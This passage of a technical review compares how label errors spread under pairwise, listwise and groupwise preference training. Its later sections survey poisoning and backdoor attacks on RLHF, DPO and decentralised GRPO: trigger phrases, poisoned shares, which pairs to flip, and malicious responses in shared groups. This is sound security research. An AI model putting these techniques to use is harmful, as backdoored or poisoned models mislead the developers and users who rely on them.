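These figures depend heavily on how close the top two competitors were, and they are a poor measure of how far the scores moved. The basketball result also shows that such fragility isn't specific to language models or subjective votes. Treating models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied helped only somewhat, since changing the top group on Chatbot Arena then took 29 votes, still only 0.05% of the data. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) extends this kind of analysis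 to added or flipped votes.

### Why training data form a different graph

A leaderboard compares a small number of models repeatedly, so its graph is connected and each model has thousands of results. In preference data for training a language model, annotators usually compare a response only with other responses to the same prompt. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts therefore formed about 33,000 separate graphs of four to nine responses each. In a dataset with two responses per prompt, every graph is a single edge.

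No path connects the graph for one prompt to the graph for another. If each response had its own independent score, a wrong label could never affect another prompt, and the leaderboard results would not carry over. Methods that add implied comparisons, such as GraphDPO, also build one graph per prompt, so even in the worst case, the comparisons implied by a false link involve only the handful of responses to that prompt.

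The graph for a single prompt often has too little data for a finite fit. Han and colleagues cite a 1957 theorem by Ford that the best-fitting scores are finite only if a chain of wins leads from each item to every other. A single ranking never meets this condition because its top response is never beaten, so the training loss keeps falling as that response's score rises. The scores then depend on how long training lasts and on any penalty for large scores. The Laplacian formula assumes a finite best fit, so it doesn't apply to such a graph on its own.

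What connects the prompts is the network itself. In a simplified reward model that scores each response as a weighted sum of its features, let $x$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in the mislabeled pair, and let $z$ be the same difference for any other pair. If the fit is finite and unique, flipping the label changes the predicted gap of the other pair by about

$$-z^\top H^{-1} x, \qquad H = \sum_n w_n\, x_n x_n^\top,$$

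where the sum covers every labelled pair and $w_n$ is $p(1-p)$ for that pair. The leaderboard is the special case in which each item's only feature is its identity, and $H$ then becomes the Laplacian.

On a leaderboard, no gap can change by more than the misjudged pair's gap does, but in the general case, with shared features, another pair's gap can change more. If another pair differs in the same way as the mislabeled pair but twice as strongly, so that $z = 2x$, its predicted gap changes by twice as much. For example, if the mislabeled pair differs mainly in length, the error may have its largest effect on a prompt where one answer is much longer than the other.

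*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example of how shared parameters can connect responses under a pairwise loss. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy is too restricted to score each one independently. With ten comparisons for each pair, DPO made the best response the most likely, at 48%. With 50 comparisons between the other two responses and only five for each pair that included the best one, DPO made the best response the least likely, at 21%. The additional comparisons didn't include the best response, but they changed a parameter that also controlled its probability.

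## Do rankings or pairs hold up better when labels are corrupted in experiments?

Based on the gradient calculations, Plackett-Luce should withstand some errors better than pairwise training and others worse, though training on thousands of prompts may remove much of the difference. Several research groups have trained models on wrong or unreliable labels and compared the results, but most of them changed other things besides the loss.

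### Corrupted rankings of real responses

Wu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this question. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with four responses per prompt, each with quality scores. They used DPO to train on pairs and the Plackett-Luce loss to train on whole rankings. Before training, they corrupted 40% or all of the rankings, either by swapping the two neighbours with the closest scores (near-tie) or by promoting a lower response to first place (top-rank). Each trained model then scored the responses to held-out prompts, and the researchers used Kendall's τ to compare its order with the unaltered ranking.

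The table shows τ for the two losses without the paper's robust correction, with the change from clean training in brackets.

| Training rankings | 0.6B, DPO | 0.6B, Plackett-Luce | 8B, DPO | 8B, Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.316 | 0.362 |
| Near-tie, 40% | 0.266 (−0.032) | 0.268 (−0.020) | 0.291 (−0.025) | 0.348 (−0.014) |
| Near-tie, 100% | 0.261 (−0.037) | 0.244 (−0.044) | 0.281 (−0.035) | 0.322 (−0.040) |
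| Top-rank, 40% | 0.244 (−0.054) | 0.243 (−0.045) | 0.302 (−0.014) | 0.321 (−0.041) |
| Top-rank, 100% | 0.036 (−0.262) | 0.119 (−0.169) | 0.039 (−0.277) | 0.103 (−0.259) |

Plackett-Luce leads most clearly when every ranking has the wrong response on top. Both losses still do badly there, since random ordering would average zero. If the worst response was always the one moved to the top, a model that reproduced the corrupted rankings perfectly would also score zero, because three of its six pairs would be right and three wrong.

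At 40% top-rank corruption, the 8B model scored higher with Plackett-Luce than with DPO (0.321 against 0.302), but Plackett-Luce lost more from its clean score (0.041 against 0.014). A developer choosing a loss would care most about the final score. The drop is the better guide to whether listwise training spreads errors, and by that measure DPO held up better.

The same experiment with an older model family, Qwen2.5, gave these scores:

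| Training rankings | 0.5B, DPO | 0.5B, Plackett-Luce | 7B, DPO | 7B, Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.239 | 0.251 | 0.333 | 0.390 |
| Near-tie, 40% | 0.206 | 0.225 | 0.365 | 0.368 |
| Near-tie, 100% | 0.209 | 0.236 | not reported | not reported |
| Top-rank, 40% | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.138 | 0.341 |
| Top-rank, 100% | −0.016 | 0.051 | not reported | not reported |

Plackett-Luce had the higher score in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and corruption across both families, and the smaller drop in 10. Under full top-rank corruption, its advantage ranged from 0.064 to 0.083 across the three models tested.

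Despite that advantage, Qwen2.5-0.5B did little better than chance at finding the best response under full top-rank corruption. Its first choice was correct 26.0% of the time with Plackett-Luce and 26.7% with DPO, and guessing would give 25%. The remaining signal was in the order of the other responses, since a ranking such as D, A, B, C still puts A, B and C in the right order.

### How much of the gap could be chance?

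At 40% top-rank corruption, DPO lost 0.195 on Qwen2.5-7B but 0.014 on Qwen3-8B, although the two models are about the same size. On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO also scored better after near-tie corruption than after clean training. Ordinary variation between training runs is the simpler explanation, though wrong labels could conceivably act as a helpful regulariser.

Wu and colleagues give no number of random seeds and no error bars for these experiments, but other results in the paper allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty. The two results for clean Plackett-Luce training of Qwen3-0.6B are close, at 0.288 and 0.291. The two results for one clean setting of the robust loss are 0.284 and 0.261, a difference of 0.023, which is larger than the gap between DPO and Plackett-Luce on the 8B model at 40% top-rank corruption.

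The test set also seems to have only 300 prompts, since the first-choice accuracies in the detailed results for Qwen3-0.6B are all multiples of 1/300. Kendall's τ for a random ranking of four items has a standard deviation of 0.49, so an average over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 0.03. Comparing two models on the same prompts removes some of this error, but gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 are still uninformative. The full top-rank result is more believable because it recurs in three models. An offline run took only about an hour on the researchers' hardware, so repeated runs would have been practical and very helpful.

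### Which pair did DPO see?

The Plackett-Luce model also received more information than the DPO model, because it trained on the order of all four responses rather than on chosen–rejected pairs. Under the simple assumptions used earlier, one random pair per ranking gives estimates with almost four times the variance of Plackett-Luce, so the listwise model should have some advantage even when every label is right. The clean 8B models fit this. On the UltraFeedback rankings, Plackett-Luce scored 0.362 and DPO scored 0.316. The gap was smaller on RewardBench, a public test of whether a model can pick the better of two responses, where Plackett-Luce scored 62.0 and DPO scored 60.9.

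The rule for choosing the pair also determines how many of DPO's labels are wrong, and Wu and colleagues do not describe their rule. The table shows the effect of some common rules on a corrupted ranking of four.

| Pair taken from the corrupted ranking | Chance of a wrong label after swapping two neighbours | Chance of a wrong label after promoting the worst response |
|---|---|---|
| First against last | 0 | 1 |
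| First against a random other | 1/3 if the top two swapped, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Any two at random | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| All six pairs | 1/6 of the pairs | 1/2 of the pairs |

Suppose DPO trains on the first and last responses in each ranking. Swapping neighbours then never produces a wrong label, because the response now in first place is still better than the one in last, but moving the worst response to first place always does. If every ranking were corrupted this second way, DPO would train entirely on wrong labels, while Plackett-Luce would still receive three correct orderings per list. A gap between the two could then come from the choice of pair rather than the loss. Training the all-pairs loss on the same corrupted rankings would remove this difference, but the experiment has no such baseline.

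### How many wrong rankings does it take to change the order?

The corruption in this experiment also happens to suit Plackett-Luce, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose many annotators rank the same four responses. A share $\varepsilon$ gives the corrupted order D, A, B, C, and the rest give the correct order A, B, C, D. Each response has its own free score, and training continues until the loss reaches its minimum.

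Under the all-pairs loss, the fitted scores put the responses in order of their average number of wins per ranking. D wins three comparisons in each corrupted ranking and none in a correct one, for an average of $3\varepsilon$. C wins one comparison in each correct ranking and none in a corrupted one, for an average of $1-\varepsilon$. D therefore passes C when

$$3\varepsilon > 1 - \varepsilon, \qquad \text{that is, when } \varepsilon > 25\%.$$

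This happens while most annotators still prefer C to D, because D also collects false wins against A and B. The Plackett-Luce thresholds have no such simple formula, so the values below were solved numerically. The lower half of the table covers annotators who move the best response to last place, giving B, C, D, A.

| Change in the fitted order | Corrupted share needed, all pairs | Corrupted share needed, Plackett-Luce |
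|---|---|---|
| Promoted worst response passes the third | 25% | 44% |
| Promoted worst response passes the second | 50% | 64% |
| Promoted worst response passes the best | 75% | 78% |
| Buried best response falls below the second | 25% | 22% |
| Buried best response falls below the third | 50% | 36% |
| Buried best response falls below the worst | 75% | 56% |

It takes more corrupted rankings to change the order under Plackett-Luce than under the all-pairs loss when the errors are promotions, but fewer when they are burials. Wu and colleagues tested promotions and near-tie swaps, neither of which can move the best of four responses to the bottom, so their experiment leaves out burials, the kind of error that Plackett-Luce handles worst.

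Their 40% condition is between the two thresholds in the first row, so if the promoted response was always the worst, the all-pairs loss would misplace it and Plackett-Luce would not. The measured scores do not show this difference on the 0.6B model, where both losses finished at 0.24. But the calculation assumes many rankings of one list, whereas in practice each prompt usually has a single ranking and the model has to generalise from other prompts.

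Random corruption is much less dangerous than either pattern. If annotators replaced some rankings with random orders, the fitted scores would move closer together, but even a small share of correct rankings would keep them in the correct order under both losses, because random rankings favour no response over another.

### Longer lists ranked by a reward model

In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues relied on the reward model's own errors instead of corrupting the labels. The Qwen3 models generated their own responses during training, and a fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked them. They compared training with two responses per prompt to training with four. The Plackett-Luce loss is the same as the pairwise loss when there are two responses, so this comparison varies list length within one family of objectives.

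| Measure, without the robust term | 0.6B, two responses | 0.6B, four responses | 8B, two responses | 8B, four responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward gain over the starting model | 252.5 | 261.5 | 482.1 | 467.0 |
| Reward model prefers the trained model's response | 61.7% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4 prefers it to the dataset's chosen response | 7.8% | 5.9% | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| Kendall's τ with the reward model's ranking | 0.121 | 0.152 | 0.223 | 0.218 |

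Doubling the list brought no consistent benefit. As an outside judge, GPT-4 preferred the models no more often after training on four responses than before it, when they had scored 5.9% and 24.6%. Wu and colleagues think longer lists gave the model more information but also required the reward model to make finer distinctions, which it got wrong more often.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody measured the reward model's error rate at either length. The results would look similar if the extra comparisons were correct but redundant. The four-response runs also had twice as many responses per prompt to learn from, so only matching the two-response runs is a slightly worse result than it appears.

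### Flipped labels in small networks

*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) compared pairwise and listwise training on a synthetic task with 5%, 10% or 20% of labels flipped. The models were small networks of about 8,000 to 260,000 parameters that chose among four items, with true rewards set by another network. The score is the probability that the trained model gives to the item with the highest true reward, averaged over ten seeds; guessing would score 0.25.

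The method, anchored direct preference optimization, subtracts a reference model's log-probabilities from those of the model being trained. It can use hard labels, which mark one item as the winner, or soft labels, which give each item a probability of being preferred.

| Labels flipped | Pairs, no reference, hard labels | Pairs, reference, hard labels | Pairs, reference, soft labels | Lists, reference, best variant |
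|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.707 | 0.734 | 0.775 | 0.780 |
| 10% | 0.643 | 0.744 | 0.730 | 0.800 |
| 20% | 0.559 | 0.702 | 0.714 | 0.743 |

Wang calls the version without a reference "Standard DPO" and reports improvements of 12% to 93% over such baselines across 12 noise settings. But the DPO of Rafailov and colleagues already has a reference model. With hard labels and a fixed reference, the anchored pairwise loss is ordinary DPO with $\beta = 1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a temperature unrelated to Kendall's τ. The second column of scores is therefore the fairer pairwise baseline. At 20% flips, adding the reference raises the score by 0.143, and then switching from pairs to lists adds another 0.041. The 93% improvement compares two pairwise methods with soft labels under a different kind of noise, so it doesn't involve lists.

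The listwise column also benefits from selection, because Wang reports the best listwise variant separately for each setting. If we choose the best pairwise variant in the same way, the listwise lead is 0.005 at 5% flips, 0.056 at 10% and 0.029 at 20%. Most of the averages have a standard deviation of up to 0.05 across seeds, or a standard error of up to about 0.016, so only the lead at 10% is well outside the noise. In another version of the paper, pairwise training was ahead at 20% flips.

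As in the larger Qwen3 model, a higher score did not mean a smaller drop. Raising the flip rate from 5% to 20% lowered the score by 0.037 for the listwise method, 0.032 for the anchored pairwise method with hard labels, and 0.061 for the pairwise method with soft labels.

Other parts of the design also make it hard to attribute the listwise lead to the lists themselves. The listwise models saw the whole group of four items, while the pairwise ones saw only a sample of its pairs. The reference model had trained for 30 steps on clean data, so every anchored run used some uncorrupted information, which a developer with a noisy dataset might not have. In one noisy setting, Wang kept the listwise loss and varied only the reference. Refreshing it every five passes through the data, instead of freezing it at the start, raised the score from 0.702 to 0.780, a bigger change than the listwise lead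 at any flip rate.

The listwise objective here also differs from Plackett-Luce. It uses a single softmax over the four items and trains the model's probabilities $p_i$ to match target probabilities $q_i$. The gradient on item $i$'s log-probability is $(p_i - q_i)/\tau$, so replacing a correct target with a corrupted one changes it by

$$\frac{q_i^{\text{correct}} - q_i^{\text{corrupted}}}{\tau},$$

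whatever the model's current scores. A clean item receives an excess gradient only if the error changes its own target probability. Under Plackett-Luce, by contrast, the excess gradient depends on the scores and on the item's place in the list. Even a clean win for this method would not settle how rankings under Plackett-Luce respond to errors.

### Two losses, one kind of ranking

The robot-arm study by Katkuri and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss, because Plackett-Luce and the all-pairs loss learned from the same kind of ranking. GPT-5.6 Luna ranked the images, and both methods had four ranking requests in each of 182 training rounds. The table gives the percentage of final attempts that succeeded, averaged over five seeds.

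| Images per ranking | Opening a drawer, Plackett-Luce / all pairs | Closing a door, Plackett-Luce / all pairs | Pressing a button, Plackett-Luce / all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74 / 83 | 40 / 44 | 22 / 36 |
| 4 | 86 / 84 | 48 / 52 | 41 / 45 |
| 5 | 81 / 89 | 54 / 47 | 26 / 7 |

The all-pairs loss had the higher average success rate in six of the nine comparisons. Across all nine, it averaged 54% and Plackett-Luce averaged 52%. The largest gap favoured Plackett-Luce, on the button task with groups of five images (p = 0.045), but it was not significant after correction for the nine comparisons (p = 0.405).

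The experiment could have missed a sizeable difference, since many of the averages have standard errors of 10 to 20 percentage points. Individual runs also varied widely in a smaller test with one ranking request per round. On the drawer task with groups of three, one seed gave 15% success with Plackett-Luce and 100% with all pairs, while the next gave 85% with Plackett-Luce and 0% with all pairs. Either seed alone would have suggested a large effect, but in opposite directions, which is a good reason to be careful with the single results from language models.

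Nobody added errors to these rankings, so the study tests the losses on a real judge's mistakes, which occur at an unknown rate. The two losses also trained on different rankings, because each robot collected its own images as it learned, and the judge ranked those. The labels probably could have been better, because robots trained on the simulator's true reward succeeded 100% of the time on the door task and 88% on the button task, far above the results with either loss. Errors in fitting the reward may explain part of that gap. In preliminary trials with a weaker judge, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, no robot learned to complete its task.

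The study also tested a method that asked the judge about one pair of images at a time, with the same four requests per round. This gave four comparisons per round, while four rankings of five images give 40. The pairwise method's success rates on the three tasks were 89%, 39% and 38%, about as good as those of the rankings, so the tenfold increase in comparisons brought no detectable benefit. Judging two images is easier than ordering five, so the pairs may have contained fewer mistakes, but the researchers did not measure this.

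### Counting wrong documents or wrong pairs

Search engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. They train ranking functions on documents that human assessors label as relevant or irrelevant to a query. Some methods predict each document's label separately (pointwise), some compare two documents at a time (pairwise), and others use the whole results list (listwise). When an assessor mislabels a document, the effect on training depends on how many pairs include that document.

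Suppose a query has two relevant documents and eight irrelevant ones, so the correct labels produce 2 × 8 = 16 training pairs. If an assessor marks one irrelevant document as relevant, the labels produce 3 × 7 = 21 pairs, and seven are wrong. If the assessor instead marks a relevant document as irrelevant, they produce 1 × 9 = 9 pairs, and one is wrong. Both errors mislabel 10% of the documents, but the first makes 33% of the pairs wrong and the second makes 11% wrong. A false positive reward in GRPO has the same structure.

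Niu, Lan and colleagues (2015), in *Which noise affects algorithm robustness for learning to rank*, asked which measure of noise matters for the trained ranker. One candidate is the share of corrupted document pairs, which can be counted the same way for pointwise, pairwise and listwise methods. If that share predicts the damage to the ranker, experiments that corrupt labels in different ways can be compared.

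The UltraFeedback results allow a rough check. A near-tie swap reverses one of a ranking's six pairs, so corrupting every ranking this way reverses 17% of all pairs. Top-rank corruption of 40% of the rankings reverses 20% of all pairs if the worst response is always promoted, or 13% if the three lower responses are equally likely to be promoted. The two conditions therefore reverse similar shares of pairs, even though the first corrupts every ranking and the second only 40% of them.

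| Model | Drop in τ, all rankings with a near-tie swap | Drop in τ, 40% of rankings with a top-rank error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, Plackett-Luce | 0.044 | 0.045 |
| Qwen3-8B, Plackett-Luce | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Plackett-Luce | 0.015 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, DPO | 0.037 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | 0.030 | 0.040 |

For Plackett-Luce on the two Qwen3 models, the drops are almost identical, as we would expect from counting pairs. The other rows fit that expectation less well. For DPO, this could be because the share of wrong pairs in the full rankings differs from the share among the pairs it trained on. With so few runs, the close matches could also be luck.

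Search researchers have also trained rankers on labels generated by an older ranker, and the new ranker can far outperform the older one. As with reward errors in GRPO, labelling mistakes can average out only when they are scattered rather than consistent.

All these experiments measure the effect of corrupting a share of the data or using an imperfect judge throughout. None changes a single label and retrains. The effect of one label among thousands would be hard to detect in a language model because it would be much smaller than the difference between two training runs with different seeds. An experiment could hold the seed and data order fixed, corrupt the same ranking for each loss, and repeat this for many rankings. That would directly measure how far one error spreads, including its effect on responses to other prompts.

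## What do poisoning attacks on RLHF and DPO show?

An attacker can choose which judgments to corrupt, make every error favour the same behaviour, and limit the errors to prompts that contain a secret phrase. In published attacks, corrupting 0.5% to 5% of the training pairs has sometimes changed a model's behaviour. Nearly all of these attacks target pairwise objectives, so they are better evidence about the effect of coordinated errors than about the effect of linking responses in a list or group.

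### Errors that agree with one another

A simplified reward model shows why coordination matters. Suppose it scores each response as a weighted sum of fixed features. For each labelled pair, let $x_i$ be the first response's features minus the second's, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. The best-fitting weights $w$ satisfy

$$\sum_i \sigma(w^\top x_i)\, x_i = \sum_i y_i\, x_i.$$

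The labels enter the equation only through the sum on the right, so two attacks that flip different pairs but change this sum by the same amount produce the same reward model.

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs. In each pair, one response is longer by a fixed amount, and the correct label depends only on accuracy, which is unrelated to length. If annotators flip 1,000 labels at random, about half the flips favour the longer response and half favour the shorter one, with a typical imbalance of about 32. If an attacker instead flips 1,000 pairs in which the shorter response won, all 1,000 errors favour the longer response. Both sets of flips weaken the accuracy signal by about 2%, but the attacker's set pushes the model towards long responses about 32 times as hard.

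*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) used this property to look for attacks that need fewer flipped labels. It started with an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model write longer responses, then searched for a smaller set of flips with the same effect on the sum. Across three models trained with DPO, the new attack needed 8% to 13% fewer flips on a dataset of 73,907 pairs and 20% to 30% fewer on one of 160,800 pairs. A larger dataset contains more pairs that can substitute for one another.

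Using fewer flips sometimes weakened the attack. On the larger dataset, the original attack made Phi-3.5-mini's responses 55% longer, while the version with 30% fewer flips made them 27% longer. The theory assumes fixed features, but DPO training changes the whole network, so two sets of flips with the same sum can produce different language models.

Backdoor attacks coordinate corrupted labels in another way, by tying them to a trigger. The attacker adds a secret phrase to some prompts and reverses their labels, so that the model misbehaves only when the phrase appears. Even if the attacker corrupts just 0.5% of the dataset, all the labels on prompts with the phrase are wrong. A model that can learn separate preferences for prompts with and without the phrase therefore minimizes its loss by fully reversing its preferences when the phrase appears, however small the poisoned share. The share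 mainly affects how quickly training gets there. Without a trigger, random flips would have to affect more than 50% of the labels to reverse the same preference.

### From the reward model to the language model

In an early study of such backdoors, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that they entered the reward model much more easily than the final language model. They poisoned 42,537 harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF, trained reward models based on LLaMA-2, and measured how often each one gave the human-preferred response the higher score.

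| Poisoned pairs | 7B accuracy, no trigger | 7B accuracy, with trigger | 13B accuracy, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

A 7B model that reversed all its clean judgments would score about 27%, so the reversal is nearly complete at 5% poison. At 0.5% (212 pairs), accuracy has already moved two thirds of the way there. Accuracy without the trigger doesn't fall, so an ordinary test would not reveal the attack.

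Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned reward models to train language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. On 224 test prompts, the trigger made the models' responses clearly more harmful only when at least 5% of the pairs were poisoned. Limiting the attack to one harmful topic lowered this threshold to 3%. Running two rounds of PPO instead of one also lowered it to 3%, though the backdoor was weaker.

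The language model is harder to poison because the attacker labels only the responses in the preference dataset. During PPO, the model writes its own responses, and it has to produce harmful ones before the poisoned reward model can reinforce them. The attack also depended on the developers reusing the poisoned prompts at this stage.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) followed a different attack, which used no trigger, through both stages. They added pairs that favoured responses mentioning a chosen company or group in a positive or negative light, equal to 1% of the pairs in one dataset and 4.6% in another. They also added such responses to the initial fine-tuning examples.

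On HH-RLHF, the poisoned reward models preferred the planted response to the one people had chosen in 88% of comparisons on average, compared with 22% for a clean reward model. On SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers, the poisoned models preferred the planted response 90% of the time, but the clean model already did so 65% of the time. The quality of the planted text may therefore explain much of the SHP result.

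In best-of-N training, the language model wrote 32 responses to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the language model trained on those picks. After three rounds, the attack had succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment. An attack counted as successful if mentions of the target were rising and appeared in at least 10% of top-ranked responses. In ten combinations, all with positive sentiment, nearly every prompt produced a mention.

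Best-of-N is a simple form of groupwise training, and it can amplify a rare behaviour without any normalization. The attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model already produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of samples. At that rate, 83% of groups of 32 samples would contain at least one mention. A reward model that always ranked such a response first would put mentions into 83% of the next round's training examples, and the other 31 responses in each of those groups would have no effect. The poisoned reward models were less consistent, and one round of training usually about doubled the frequency of mentions.

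This amplification required the poisoned reward model. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to select from the same samples, it rarely selected one with a mention until most of the samples had one.

### Does DPO need less poison than PPO?

DPO has no separate reward model, so an attack on its preference data might reach the language model more easily. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reported in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough for an attack on DPO to work, compared with at least 4% for PPO. The PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, who themselves put the threshold at 5%. Both studies used the same harmlessness data and a similar backdoor, and both included Llama 2 7B.

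The PPO threshold is for pairs the attacker chose at random, whereas for the 0.5% result, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a DPO model on clean data, then poisoned the pairs in which it most strongly favoured the correct response. The table shows how harmful GPT-4 rated Llama 2 7B's responses, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Poisoned pairs | Random pairs, 2 epochs | Selected pairs, 2 epochs | Random pairs, 5 epochs | Selected pairs, 5 epochs |
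|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Selected poison at 0.5% did almost no harm after two epochs (passes through the data), but after five it did as much harm as 4% random poison. The amount of poison needed also varied by model. On Mistral 7B after five epochs, the trigger's effect, measured by a clean reward model, was 1.62 with 0.5% selected poison and 4.57 with 1%.

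When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that DPO needed about 4% to 5% poison, much like PPO. The reported gap between 0.5% for DPO and 4% for PPO therefore mostly reflects an attacker with more information in the DPO case. PPO may still resist a well-informed attacker better than DPO does. Rando and Tramèr poisoned the conversations where a clean reward model saw the largest difference in harmfulness, and this helped the attack little. But they used a different selection rule, and they tested it on the full PPO pipeline only at 3% poison.

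The sum of labels suggests why choosing which pairs to flip makes an attack on DPO more effective. In a log-linear policy, the model's preference for one response over another is proportional to how far their feature difference points in the learned direction. Flipping the pairs with the strongest preferences therefore pushes most directly against that direction. But the best pairs to flip depend on the model, so an attacker without access to it would have to guess. The top 0.5% of pairs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B had a 22% overlap, and those for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with either.

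The trigger mattered more than how the poisoned pairs were selected. Without a trigger, poisoning 25% of the pairs by selection had about the same effect as poisoning 50% at random, and both were weaker than a backdoor attack on randomly chosen pairs.

A theoretical comparison reached nearly the opposite conclusion about DPO. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many artificial pairs an attacker must add to make training produce a chosen target policy. For DPO with a log-linear policy and no clean data, the number is about

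$$n_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\lambda}{0.28}\left(\lVert \theta_{\text{target}} - \theta_{\text{ref}} \rVert - \delta\right)^2.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{target}}$ and $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the parameters of the target and reference policies, $\delta$ is how far the trained parameters may end up from the target, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. If $\delta$ is small, a target twice as far from the reference needs about four times as many pairs. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible relative to RLHF as the distance between the target and the reference grows.

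Their bound guarantees little for large datasets. Having $\bar{n}$ clean pairs lowers the guaranteed minimum by $\bar{n}$, which can make it negative. With 42,537 clean pairs and $\lambda = 1$, the minimum is positive only if the two parameter vectors are more than about 109 apart.

The penalty also explains much of the difference between the methods. Substituting $\omega = \beta(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})$ turns Nika and colleagues' DPO loss into their reward model loss, but with a penalty of $\lambda/\beta^2$ instead of $\lambda$. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, DPO is therefore equivalent to training the reward model with a penalty 100 times as strong at $\beta = 0.1$. With no clean data, an attack on DPO then needs about 100 times as many poisoned pairs as an attack on the reward model, at any distance. Matching the penalties would remove this difference.

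### How well does the poisoned share predict the harm?

The same share of poison can have very different effects on different models. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models with DPO. In one test, 3% of HH-RLHF was poisoned so that a trigger made the model mention a chosen brand, politician or political topic. Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised the rate of mentions by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen1.5-14B. Larger models were not consistently more resistant to the attack.

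The trigger's wording mattered just as much. For Llama-3-8B and a single target, the increase was 5 percentage points with one trigger and 97 with another. A threshold such as 0.5% or 5% therefore applies to one combination of model, target and trigger, and is a poor guide to the others.

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned data from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with it. Their fitted curve suggests that small amounts of poison have little effect, although they conclude that even a minimal amount can change a model substantially. For Llama-3-8B and the same target, the curve gives a mention rate of 0.06% with no poison, 0.07% at 0.1% poison, 0.25% at 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%, so nearly all of the increase comes between 3% and 5%.

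Another experiment compared five preference losses on Llama-2-7B, using poison that reversed helpfulness or harmlessness labels. The table shows averages over the two kinds of poison, in points on the scale of the reward model that scored the responses.

| Loss | Drop in quality with the trigger | Change in quality without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 4.6 |
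| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |

IPO, which trains towards a fixed gap between the two responses instead of widening it without limit, did best on prompts with the trigger, but the poison also changed its behaviour on ordinary prompts more than any other method's. rDPO, which corrects for random label flips, barely improved on DPO, which makes sense because the errors in a backdoor attack are not random.

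All five losses handle one pair at a time, so this comparison doesn't test coupling. In separate attacks on UltraFeedback, Fu and colleagues kept only the best response to each prompt and one random alternative. The full dataset could have supported a comparison with listwise losses.

The results show that poison can spread widely under a pairwise loss. In one test, the trigger was a line in the prompt giving the year as 2024 or 2025. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for earlier years and 27 for the two trigger years. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at 28 and 32, although neither year had appeared in training. The model had apparently learned to respond to any year after 2023.

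### Poisoned responses in shared groups

The nearest evidence on groupwise training comes from decentralised GRPO, in which participants write responses, share them, and each train their own model on the combined groups. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied this setup with one malicious participant out of four. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics and coding problems, with 12 responses per prompt, and repeated each experiment with five seeds.

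The malicious participant submitted responses with correct final answers but added unwanted content, such as an irrelevant phrase or false arithmetic. Within 40 training steps, almost all of the honest participants' responses contained the phrase. The arithmetic attack reached about 90%, and an attack that inserted an unwanted software library into code exceeded 50%. Another attack more than doubled the length of responses.

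In these experiments, the automatic checker correctly applied its rules for the answer and the format, and the malicious responses passed both checks. GRPO then gave each response a single advantage that applied to every word in it, so training reinforced the unwanted phrase along with the correct solution. Any method that gives one score to a whole response could have this problem, whether or not it compares responses within a group.

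The following example separates this harm from the effect of normalization. Suppose a group contains three malicious responses, each with a reward of 1, and nine honest responses, some of which are correct.

| Honest responses that are right | Malicious response's advantage, GRPO | Malicious response's advantage, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 9 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 of 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
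| 9 of 9 | 0 | 0 |

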